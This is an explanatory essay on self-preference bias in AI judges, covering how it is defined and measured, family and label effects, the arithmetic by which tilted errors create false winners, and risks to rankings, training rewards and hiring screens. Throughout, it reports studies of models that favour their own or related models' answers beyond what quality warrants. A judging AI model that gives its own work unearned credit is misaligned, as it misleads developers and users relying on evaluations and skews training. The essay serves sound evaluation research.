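# Why disproportionate self-preference in AI judges matters

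## What is an AI judge, and when is its self-preference disproportionate?

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or accepts answers. A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Other models usually write the answers, but sometimes the judge has written one itself. Self-preference is the judge's tendency to rate its own answer above the rest. This can be justified, because a strong model's answers often deserve the higher mark. Self-preference is disproportionate when the judge favours its own answers more than their quality warrants.

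Developers use AI judges because the alternatives are slow or do not exist. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a travel post about Hawaii is engaging, or whether an account of inflation would suit a five-year-old. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes tasks like these in MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. People can grade the answers, but Zheng and colleagues describe human grading as exceptionally slow and costly. To test whether GPT-4 could do it instead, they compared its verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time on the first turn of each question, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

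However, a judge can have high average agreement with people and still favor its own answers, because this bias affects only the comparisons that include one of its answers.

### One question, three ways to grade it

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A reads, "Ten minutes from when the water boils, then straight into cold water." Answer B reads, "Eggs are a lovely source of protein! Boil yours gently until it is done the way you like it."

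In pairwise comparison, the judge sees the question and both answers, then picks the better answer or calls a tie. Here it should pick A. This format can reveal small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict a good deal. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and showed judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24%. This was a hard test because the paired answers were nearly alike. Researchers now commonly run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts contradict each other.

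In direct scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time, so A might get 9 out of 10 and B 3. This takes less computation when there are many models to compare. But the scores depend on the judge, since a lenient judge may give a 9 to an answer that a strict one would give a 7.

In rubric grading, the judge marks each item on a checklist as met or not met instead of giving an overall mark. For the egg, the items might be "gives a time in minutes", "explains how to stop the cooking" and "contains nothing false". A meets all three and B only the last. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared the three formats on instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Self-preference was clearly worse in pairwise comparison than in direct scoring or rubric grading, but rubric grading did not reliably reduce it compared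 with direct scoring.

### Where the verdicts go

The best-documented uses of AI judges are in AI development. Pombal and colleagues call AI judging the de facto way to evaluate model output. One benchmark they study, HealthBench, gives an idea of the scale, testing medical chat assistants with 5,000 cases and 48,562 distinct checklist items. They also point to work from 2025 that uses rubric verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) adds that judges select preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers from which a model learns what to produce. A biased verdict can therefore alter the next model when it is used in training, as well as misinform people who read benchmark results.

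There is less evidence on two further uses of AI judges, routing queries and screening people's documents. A router is a program that sends each query to one of several models, and a judge's verdicts can inform its choice. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, name routing among the tasks that self-preference puts at risk, but only in passing, and their main experiments concern news summaries. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models evaluate job candidates in experiments. Their results are evidence of how models behave in that role, but they don't measure how many employers use models this way.

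### Warranted and disproportionate self-preference

The suspicion that judges favour themselves goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. They compared the win rates that judges gave to six models with the win rates that humans gave. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they could not determine whether the bias existed because they had little data and the differences were small. Later papers have described the result less cautiously. For example, *UDA* (2025), on correcting pairwise judges, cites the study as revealing that models favour their own output.

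A high mark for one's own work doesn't by itself prove that the preference is disproportionate. If the judge in the egg example wrote answer A and picks A, its preference is warranted, because any competent judge would do the same. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, compared its own answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and gave itself 52.3% of the wins. A panel of three uninvolved models gave it 54.5%, so Qwen chose its own answers more often than not, but slightly less often than the panel did.

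Now suppose the judge wrote answer B and picks B. The verdict is wrong, but authorship may not be the reason. A judge that doesn't know cooking times might have picked B whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore define the bias as how much more probability a judge gives to its own inferior answer than to a similarly inferior answer from another model.

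Two of their results on a reading-comprehension test illustrate the definition. When its own answer was the worse one, Llama 4 Scout still gave it a 35.3% probability, and Qwen2.5-7B gave its own 30.0%. These figures are similar, but Scout's was 6.5 points above the probability it gave to other models' comparable failures, while Qwen's was 6.5 points below. Only Scout showed disproportionate self-preference, and Qwen2.5-7B was just a poor judge of that material.

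A judge can rank its own answer last and still show excess self-preference if it scores that answer closer to the others than it should. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated scores. When the judge's own answers are weaker, a fixed bonus for authorship partly closes the gap, so the scores look more even than they should. The excess can also be negative. In the paper's real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

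### The reference verdict

To tell whether a preference is more than quality warrants, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. They get this measure, called the reference verdict, from programs, people or other models.

Programs give the firmest check on whether an answer is correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked mathematics by matching the final answer and code by running it. But there is little need for an AI judge when a program can check the answer, and results from such tasks may not carry over to essays and advice.

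Human raters can cover the open-ended tasks, but their marks are somewhat noisy. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained raters mark each of 5,364 answers. All three gave the same mark 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), averaged only 0.28. This is probably partly because most of the marks were alike, which is known to make such measures unreliable.

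A panel of uninvolved models is a cheaper substitute for human raters, but the one that Chen, Wang and colleagues used matched human choices on only 74 of 100 sampled comparisons. A more serious weakness is that the panel and the judge may share a preference, such as one for the way language models write, and comparing their choices cannot reveal it.

### Four things a judge may favour

A judge that "prefers its own" may favour text it wrote, text from its model family, any AI-written text, or its own name. I would treat these as separate biases. The studies of grading, hiring and search test different ones, and a figure for one is not an estimate of another.

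To test whether a judge favours its own text, researchers usually have it judge blind, meaning that the prompt does not say who wrote which answer. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Zheng and colleagues set up, does the same with people and reveals the models' names only after the vote. A blind judge may still favour wording that resembles its own. Barzdukas and colleagues use one prompt that hides authorship and another that labels the summaries as "your response" and the other model's. *UDA* cites earlier work by Koo and colleagues in which showing real names reduced large models' preference for their own answers and increased small models' preference for theirs.

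Family preference is the same excess favour towards models from the judge's own developer or lineage, as when a large Qwen model judges a small one. Awuni and colleagues measured it in a design where no judge graded its own answers. Judges from four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Google's Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 comparisons. Each judge supported answers from its own family more than the other three judges supported those same answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the study shows that family preference remains when models are barred from grading themselves.

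Self-preference differs from source bias, which is a search or ranking system's preference for AI-written text over human text of similar meaning, whichever model wrote it. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between human and AI descriptions of the same product or paper, and used blind human choices as the baseline. One version of the paper conflates the two biases in its subtitle, "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the published data, in which five models each judged descriptions by all five. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. But models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other models chose them, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6.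 The data were sufficient to detect a difference of five points, but cannot rule out one of two or three. On this evidence, the models shared a preference for AI-written text, and any preference for their own was far smaller.

A model can also favour its own name when there is no text to judge. Lehr and colleagues gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two model names beside each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o sorted 98% of the words in its own favour against Gemini, Google's model. Through the programming interface, where the model apparently had no information about which model it was, the figure fell to 53%, roughly chance. Telling the model in one added line that it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, while telling it that it was Gemini made it favour Gemini almost without exception.

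Working with word lists is very different from grading, and a judge that gives a higher score to work labelled "Claude" may be responding to Claude's reputation rather than to any link with itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem with real names by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also removed the prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's picks on a seven-point scale. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not it was true, and the effect was in the same direction for all ten judges. Without labels, the judges' average preference for their own picks disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the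 quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

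## Why must a judge of answers be impartial?

Developers mostly use AI judges where nobody has checked the answers, so they use the judge's verdict in place of a verified one. The judge, or a model related to it, is often one of the models being compared. If the judge's mistakes favour that model, the totals will be wrong, and collecting more verdicts won't correct them.

### When nobody checks the verdict

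According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as asking the judge the same question several times. Asking again removes some random variation but can't reveal bias, because a judge may repeat a biased verdict as reliably as a sound one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, gives an example involving position bias, in which an answer's place in the prompt sways the verdict. Two judges in production use showed severe position bias despite a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

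The other common check is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how far this can be trusted. They had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, each with one human vote. The models judged every comparison in both orders, without seeing the systems' names. The human votes clearly favored one system in 23 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the humans on 22 of those pairs, but both missed the same one, so checking either judge against the other did not reveal the error. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the humans on only seven. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but it left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. Without the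 human votes, a developer could not tell whether requiring agreement had removed a bad judge's errors or made no difference.

### The judge among the contestants

A model that judges a ranking it also appears in could be biased, but its position alone isn't evidence that it is. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a leaderboard that ranks models by how rarely they make claims that the supplied documents don't support. The paper compares three possible judges, all of which are also ranked. Two of them put Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while the third, Gemini itself, put itself second, behind OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

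It is harder to keep a judge from grading related models than from grading itself, because a model's name may not reveal whose text it learned from. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour their "student" models, which have learned from text that the judge or a related model wrote. They consider this bias harder to detect than those already known in AI judges.

Han and Kim measured how much judges favour their own company's models. They counted a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, then compared each judge's scores with the human votes. Relative to how each judge treated other companies' models, Flash-Lite gave Google's models 0.19 more per comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic's 0.17 more, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Anthropic's 0.13 more. Flash-Lite was also the most repeatable of the five judges, giving identical verdicts every time in a test of about 500 comparisons.

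Haiku leaned the other way and scored Anthropic's models 0.14 lower. Luna showed no clear bias for or against OpenAI, but it scored Anthropic's models 0.25 higher than the human voters did. A judge can therefore favor models from a company that didn't make it.

These leans came with changes in rank. Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. The judges may have been right, since the votes record which answers users preferred, not which were correct.

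### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose two models are equally good, so each deserves to win 500 of 1,000 comparisons, and one of them is also the judge. If the judge gets 20% of the comparisons each model deserves to win wrong, it gives itself 100 of its rival's wins and gives its rival 100 of its own. On average, the result is still 500 to 500.

Now suppose the judge errs on 20% of its rival's rightful wins but only 10% of its own. It wrongly awards itself 100 wins and its rival 50, so a 500 to 500 tie becomes 550 to 450. This judge makes fewer mistakes than the first, 150 against 200, but only its mistakes produce a false winner.

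More data would not correct this error. Chance typically moves the reported share by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction with 1,000 comparisons, and by about 0.16 points with 100,000. In both cases, the reported share would still center on 55%, when the true figure is 50%.

The general case takes one line of algebra. Let $p$ be the share of wins that the judge's own model deserves, $a$ the judge's error rate on the rival's rightful wins, and $b$ its error rate on its own. The share it reports is

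$$\hat p = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

which differs from the deserved share by $(1-p)a - pb$. Roytburg and colleagues split the bias in the same way, and call the first term "unearned credit" and the second "unrecognized merit". With error rates of 20% and 10%, a model that deserves only 430 wins comes out with 501. So the lean can reverse a ranking as well as break a tie. These error rates are invented, and real tilts may well be smaller: only about a tenth of the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues measured exceeded their control baseline.

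Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, turned the direction of errors into a measure. They treat human ratings as the truth and weigh each error by how far it moves the margin between two systems. Turning a loss into a win moves the margin by 2, while turning a draw into a win moves it by 1. Errors that help the first system count as positive, and errors that help the second count as negative. The Favi-Score is the average over all errors:

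$$\Phi = \frac{\hat m - m}{E}$$

Here $m$ is the margin according to humans, $\hat m$ is the margin according to the automatic judge, and $E$ is the number of errors. The score runs from −2 to 2, and a score of 0 means the judge's margin matches the human one exactly.

In one worked example, humans prefer the first system 600 times and the second 300 times, with 100 ties. The automatic judge gets 480 of the 1,000 comparisons wrong, but the errors nearly balance, so the score is only −0.104 and the first system still wins by 470 to 220. In contrast, an error rate of 10% can reverse the order of two close systems if every error favours the worse one.

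Von Däniken and colleagues then applied the score to automatic metrics for translation, summaries and chatbots. Across pairs of systems, the size of the score had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how often the metric agreed with humans on individual items. Most of these metrics were older, specialised programs rather than language models prompted to judge, so the figure may not apply to AI judges. Still, it shows that a developer can't infer impartiality from accuracy. A metric can also rank two systems correctly but get the size of the lead wrong. For one pair of translation systems, human raters gave the better one a lead of 5.5 points, while the metric COMET-22 gave it a lead of 15.3.

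Some direct evidence suggests that collecting more verdicts fails with real AI judges. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each of 23 pairs of systems, and checked whether at least 95% of the samples favored the same system as the full set of human votes. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 pairs, a better result than single human votes gave. Sonnet failed at every available sample size on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge's win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it.

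Before seeing these results, Han and Kim also predicted that the judges' rankings would stay close to the human one even where single verdicts did not. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold they had set, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. With only nine systems, random errors at the same rates could have produced similar correlations, so the rankings alone can't show that bias caused the disagreement with the human ranking.

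A developer can correct a judge's known bias with a set of trustworthy labels, but there is a limit to how many labels the judge can then save. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge no more accurate than the models it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels an evaluation needs by more than half. Judges of the newest models are usually in this position.

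### Impartial does not mean indifferent

Impartiality allows self-preference when it is warranted. If the judge's own model deserves 700 wins out of 1,000, a perfect judge reports 700. Impartiality requires that authorship make no difference, so the judge should be as likely to misjudge a good answer from its rival as an equally good one of its own.

Equal error rates don't make the totals accurate, though. The judge that errs 20% of the time in both directions would turn those 700 deserved wins into 620, because it would change 140 of them to losses and only 60 of the 300 deserved losses to wins. It shrinks every lead to 60% of its true size, but it can reverse a lead only by chance, which matters less as the verdicts accumulate.

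A harder objection is that a partial judge may be much more accurate than an impartial one. Suppose again that two models are equally good, so each should win 500 of 1,000 comparisons, and that one of them is the judge. If it gets 5% of its rival's rightful wins wrong and 1% of its own, it makes 25 errors in its own favour and five against, and wins 520 to 480.

| Errors on the rival's rightful wins | Errors on its own rightful wins | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 | Reported result | Favi-Score |
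|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 200 | 500 to 500 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 150 | 550 to 450 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 1% | 30 | 520 to 480 | 1.33 |

Someone choosing the better of two answers, or routing queries, should clearly use the judge with 30 errors. Accepting 170 more errors just to balance them would make no sense. The Favi-Score alone would mislead here, because it is highest for the most accurate judge. It describes the average error, so multiplying it by the number of errors gives the tilt in the final margin, which is 100 wins for the second judge and 40 for the third.

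For a ranking, which judge is better depends on how close the models are. The accurate but partial judge wrongly puts its own model ahead only when that model deserves between about 479 and 500 wins. Outside that range it gets the order right, and it needs far fewer comparisons than the judge with 200 errors, which make every difference harder to detect. But close contests are common. In Han and Kim's data, human voters split no more unevenly than 60 to 40 on ten of the 33 pairs of systems.

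When two models are close in quality, more data can make a biased judge more misleading. A result of 520 to 480 could easily be luck, and a careful reader would call it a tie. Over 10,000 comparisons, the same bias would produce a result of about 5,200 to 4,800, which looks like a solid win even though the winning model is no better than its rival.

For a single decision, the best judge is the one that makes the fewest errors, whichever contestant they favour. But a judge that makes many errors can still produce a usable ranking, provided that the errors don't favour one contestant by more than the gap the ranking is meant to measure.

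### No one should judge their own cause

Courts apply a stricter standard than this argument, under which an accurate judge would face little criticism even for ruling on its own work. The rule that no one should be judge in their own cause goes back to Roman law, and English law applies it even when the judge's ruling may have been sound. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords disqualified the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, from a case between a canal company and a landowner because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), the High Court held that the appearance of bias was enough to overturn a conviction.

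Impartiality rules are strict partly because actual bias is very hard to prove in a single case, and partly because the losing side and the public need grounds to trust the result. Both reasons apply when a developer's model loses to the judge's own model, because the developer can't tell from the verdict whether its model lost on merit.

The analogy is imperfect because an AI judge owns no shares and may have no interests at all. But the company that built it has an interest, since a high ranking helps sell its models. The rule therefore fits best when a company uses its own model to grade its products against competitors' products.

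Applying the rule strictly would also discard a lot of data. Models from three companies dominated Han and Kim's sample, and removing every comparison that involved the judge's own company would have eliminated between 31% and 63% of it. Courts can usually find another judge with no stake in the case, but the most capable AI judges come from the companies whose models are competing, so a developer may have to choose between a weaker judge and one with a stake in the result.

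### One judge everywhere

When many employers rely on the same judge, its mistakes can also shut qualified people out everywhere they apply. If ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent, about one qualified applicant in ten million is rejected by all ten. If all ten use one screening program that wrongly rejects the same fifth each time, one in five is rejected by all ten. Real employers share some prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent and the true difference is smaller, but the shared program still leaves more qualified applicants with no offers.

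Some philosophers think the wrong in using a foolish hiring criterion comes from its repetition across employers, not from the mistake itself. An applicant rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but a program that applies the same criterion for most employers can shut her out of a whole line of work. Excluding her that widely needs a justification, and a foolish criterion doesn't provide one. On this view, the benefit to employers may not be enough to justify even an accurate program. A screening model that favoured applications it had helped to write would be adding a criterion of this kind, and hiring experiments have tested for such self-preference.

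*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) is often associated with this worry, but it mentions the worry only as another common concern and proves something different. In its model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next name on the same list, with the same errors. Its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

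Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when two firms rely on the same ranking, the total quality of their hires can fall. Their theorem assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice of either is better on average than its second choice. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other does, but if both adopt it, both end up worse off than if they had kept their human evaluators. An algorithm that ranked candidates almost perfectly would not have this effect, since a second opinion would add little. The loss comes from everyone relying on the same ranking, and it requires neither a bias nor an unexpected shock.

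*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the welfare loss from monoculture in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It doesn't settle how large the loss would be in several other models. The result also doesn't resolve the worry about exclusion, because even a small total loss could fall on the same few people each time.

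### Human judges have favourites too

People also favour their own work, their colleagues and their friends, so partiality alone is no reason to prefer human judges. But a single model can judge far more answers than any person could, and it applies the same bias to all of them. With a hundred human raters, some errors cancel because the raters have different favourites, but a hundred copies of one model all share the same bias.

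It is less certain whether different models share their errors. Han and Kim looked at 2,351 comparisons in which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the human voter in 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The models may share a bias, or the voters may have made odd choices that competent judges would reject. With only one vote per comparison, the data can't separate these explanations.

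AI judges are much easier to test than human ones. A researcher can give a model the same pair of answers twice, in a different order or with different labels, and the first verdict won't affect the second. Tens of thousands of verdicts from five judges cost Han and Kim about $157 in total. That doesn't include the human votes, which Chatbot Arena's users had already cast. A developer whose task had no such votes would have to pay for them.

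## How can bias be told apart from being right?

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer. This rate alone can't show whether the judge is biased, because it depends heavily on which model wrote the other answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge its own solutions to 500 mathematics problems against solutions from seven other models. It picked its own in 86% of comparisons with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, but in only 16% of comparisons with GPT-4o, even though the problems and Qwen's solutions were the same in both cases.

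Averaging over opponents doesn't solve this, because a stronger model should win more often whoever it faces. Across the 11 judges in the study, the correlation between how often a judge voted for itself and its own accuracy on the task was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Raw scores can also make a judge seem to underrate its own work. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, before adjusting for the quality of the picks, Kimi K2.6 scored its own picks 1.09 points above other models' on the seven-point scale, and Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points below.

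Researchers have therefore tried several ways to work out what a fair judge would have decided. Each method removes part of the ambiguity, but the methods don't always identify the same judges as biased.

### Answers that a program can check

Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with known answers to test judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The judges had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They compared answers to the mathematics problems, the short programming tasks in MBPP+, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. The judges saw no names and judged every pair in both orders.

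To separate right verdicts from wrong ones, Chen, Wei and colleagues kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. If both answers are right, choosing one may just be a matter of style, and if both are wrong, neither choice is correct. On the remaining questions, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct in mathematics and about 84% on factual questions. It mostly picked its own answer because that answer was right. Models that were better at a task also tended to judge it more accurately.

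But when Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong solution and its opponent had the right one, it still picked its own solution 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions. This is consistent with the first result because the judge was seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its answers with an opponent's in 100 cases where exactly one answer is right. It has the right answer in 95 cases and picks itself in 92 of them. It also picks itself in four of the five cases where it is wrong. Then 92 of its 96 votes for itself are correct, even though it picked itself in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

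The evidence is weaker than the 86% figure suggests. The figure is an average over seven opponents, weighted equally. Against five of them, Qwen picked its own wrong solution every time, but these were the weaker opponents, which can't often have solved a problem that Qwen got wrong. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, it picked its own wrong solution about half the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues also compare the 86% with Qwen's overall self-vote rate of 55%, but that rate covers every problem, including those where both solutions were right and Qwen should have called a tie, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure bias.

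More accurate models were generally more likely to stick with their own wrong answers, but there were large exceptions. In mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B is far better at solving the problems than Llama-3.2-3B, yet it picked its own wrong solution 34% of the time, compared with 33% for the smaller model.

### Answers that only other models can check

For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdict of three uninvolved models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference. They took 500 items from each of three sources: a set of general instructions (AlpacaEval), a German-to-English translation test and a test of truthfulness. Their DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives itself minus the win rate that the three models give it.

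The scores on AlpacaEval fell steeply as model size increased. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel gave it, while the gap for Qwen2.5-14B was only 2.1 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models show less self-preference and recommended them as judges.

Their mathematics helps to show what the score can and can't detect. They suppose that a judge sees the true difference in quality between two answers, $\delta$, and adds a bonus $b$ to its own. It then picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A fair judge would pick it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, so the DBG score is the average of

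$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

Because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, the same bonus has a larger effect on close contests. With a bonus of 0.5, a judge picks its own answer 62% of the time when the two answers are equally good, instead of 50%. If its own answer deserves to win 95% of the time, the bonus raises that to only 97%. So the same judge, with the same bonus, can get a DBG score of 12 points against an equal opponent and 2 points against a weak one.

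A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't separate incompetence from bias. It assumes that an unbiased judge would assess quality correctly, so any error that raises the judge's own win rate counts as bias. A judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would give itself half the wins. If the panel gave it 8% of the wins, its DBG score would be 42 points, almost exactly the score of Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though it hadn't favoured itself.

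The panel also makes its own errors. When Roytburg and colleagues reused it, its members agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the panel with human raters, the panel gave Llama-3.1-70B 66% of the wins over a smaller Llama model, and the humans gave it 63%. With 100 comparisons, that gap may be luck. But a check of this size also couldn't detect a consistent three-point bias, which would be larger than several of the biases under study.

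The panel method ran into another difficulty with commercial models. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and two others, and each reversed its verdict in more than 45% of cases when the two answers swapped places. They counted those cases as ties and set them aside. In the rest, Haiku picked its own answer 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% according to the panel. They say only that Haiku may be biased. Dropping the ties probably removed the closest contests, which alone would raise the winner's share.

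### One gap, two kinds of error

Roytburg and colleagues write their split into unearned credit and unrecognised merit with the probabilities that a judge gives its own answers. If $A$ is the share of comparisons that its own answer deserves to win, $u$ the probability it gives that answer when it is worse, and $v$ the probability when it is better, then

$$\text{bias} = (1-A)\,u - A\,(1-v)$$

For example, a judge might deserve 60% of the wins but give its own answer 0.5 of a win when it is worse and 0.9 when it is better. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is the difference, 0.14, which is also the gap between the 74% of wins the judge gives itself and the 60% it deserves.

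A different judge could have the same net figure of 0.14 if it recognized all of its own deserved wins and gave its own losing answers 0.35. The first judge's choices may reflect confusion, since they are 50/50 whenever its own answer is worse, while the second judge's choices look more certain.

A DBG score can also be small because the two errors nearly cancel. Roytburg and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-14B gave a probability of 24.9% to its own answers that had lost to Llama-3.1-70B's, although its DBG score was only 2.1 points.

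Unearned credit may also come from ignorance, as with the egg judge that didn't know cooking times. A judge that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably pick "Sydney" over "Canberra" no matter who wrote the answer.

### Another model's mistake as a control

Roytburg and colleagues test directly whether authorship matters. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's answer, according to the reference verdict. They then look for other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that rival. The judge compares one of these answers with the rival's, just as it compared its own. The self-preference on that question is

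$$\Delta = s(\text{own answer}, \text{rival}) - s(\text{other model's answer}, \text{rival})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge gives to the first answer. If several other models also lost, their scores are averaged. In the Australian example, the control might be another model's "Sydney". A judge that gives both Sydneys the same probability is ignorant of geography, but it isn't partial.

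In the worked example above, suppose the judge gives 0.45 to other models' losing answers and 0.50 to its own, an excess of 0.05. Since its own answer is worse in 40% of comparisons, favouritism accounts for 2 of the 20 points of unearned credit. Another model's losing answers would also have received the remaining 18.

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including the two by the Chen groups. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The remaining 89.6% was credit that the judges also gave to other models' losing answers.

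The 89.6% figure appears to be the average percentage by which the control shrank each estimate, since averaging the relative reductions in the 50 rows that don't concern news summaries gives that number. In those rows, judges gave their own losing answers a probability of 39% on average, of which about 5 points were excess. The abstract words the figure ambiguously, and the lay summary that Roytburg and colleagues wrote for the conference page treats it as the share of reported instances without any sign of self-preference. The detailed results fit neither version well.

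The average also combines very different judges. On the mathematics problems, seven of the 11 judges gave their own wrong solutions a lower average probability than they gave other models' wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions 54.1%, of which 20.0 points was excess, but these figures are based on only 20 solutions. On the factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, of which 23.3 points was excess, based on 58 answers. Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% is lower than the 86% from Chen, Wei and colleagues, probably because Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities instead of counting verdicts opponent by opponent.

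The control can also reverse which of two judges looks more biased. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own failed programs 50.1%, the highest figure of any judge, but it treated other models' failed programs the same way and so had no excess. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own only 25.8%, one of the lower figures, but had the largest excess, at 10.3 points.

The Qwen judges that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested on AlpacaEval show why. All of them had Llama-3.1-70B as their opponent, and Roytburg and colleagues reused the published answers.

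| Judge | Probability given to its own losing answers | Probability given to other models' losing answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge's verdicts were no better than chance, as its DBG score suggested. The larger judges were much better at rejecting bad answers, but they improved more on other models' answers than on their own. Qwen2.5-32B was about twice as likely to accept a losing answer of its own as one from another model.

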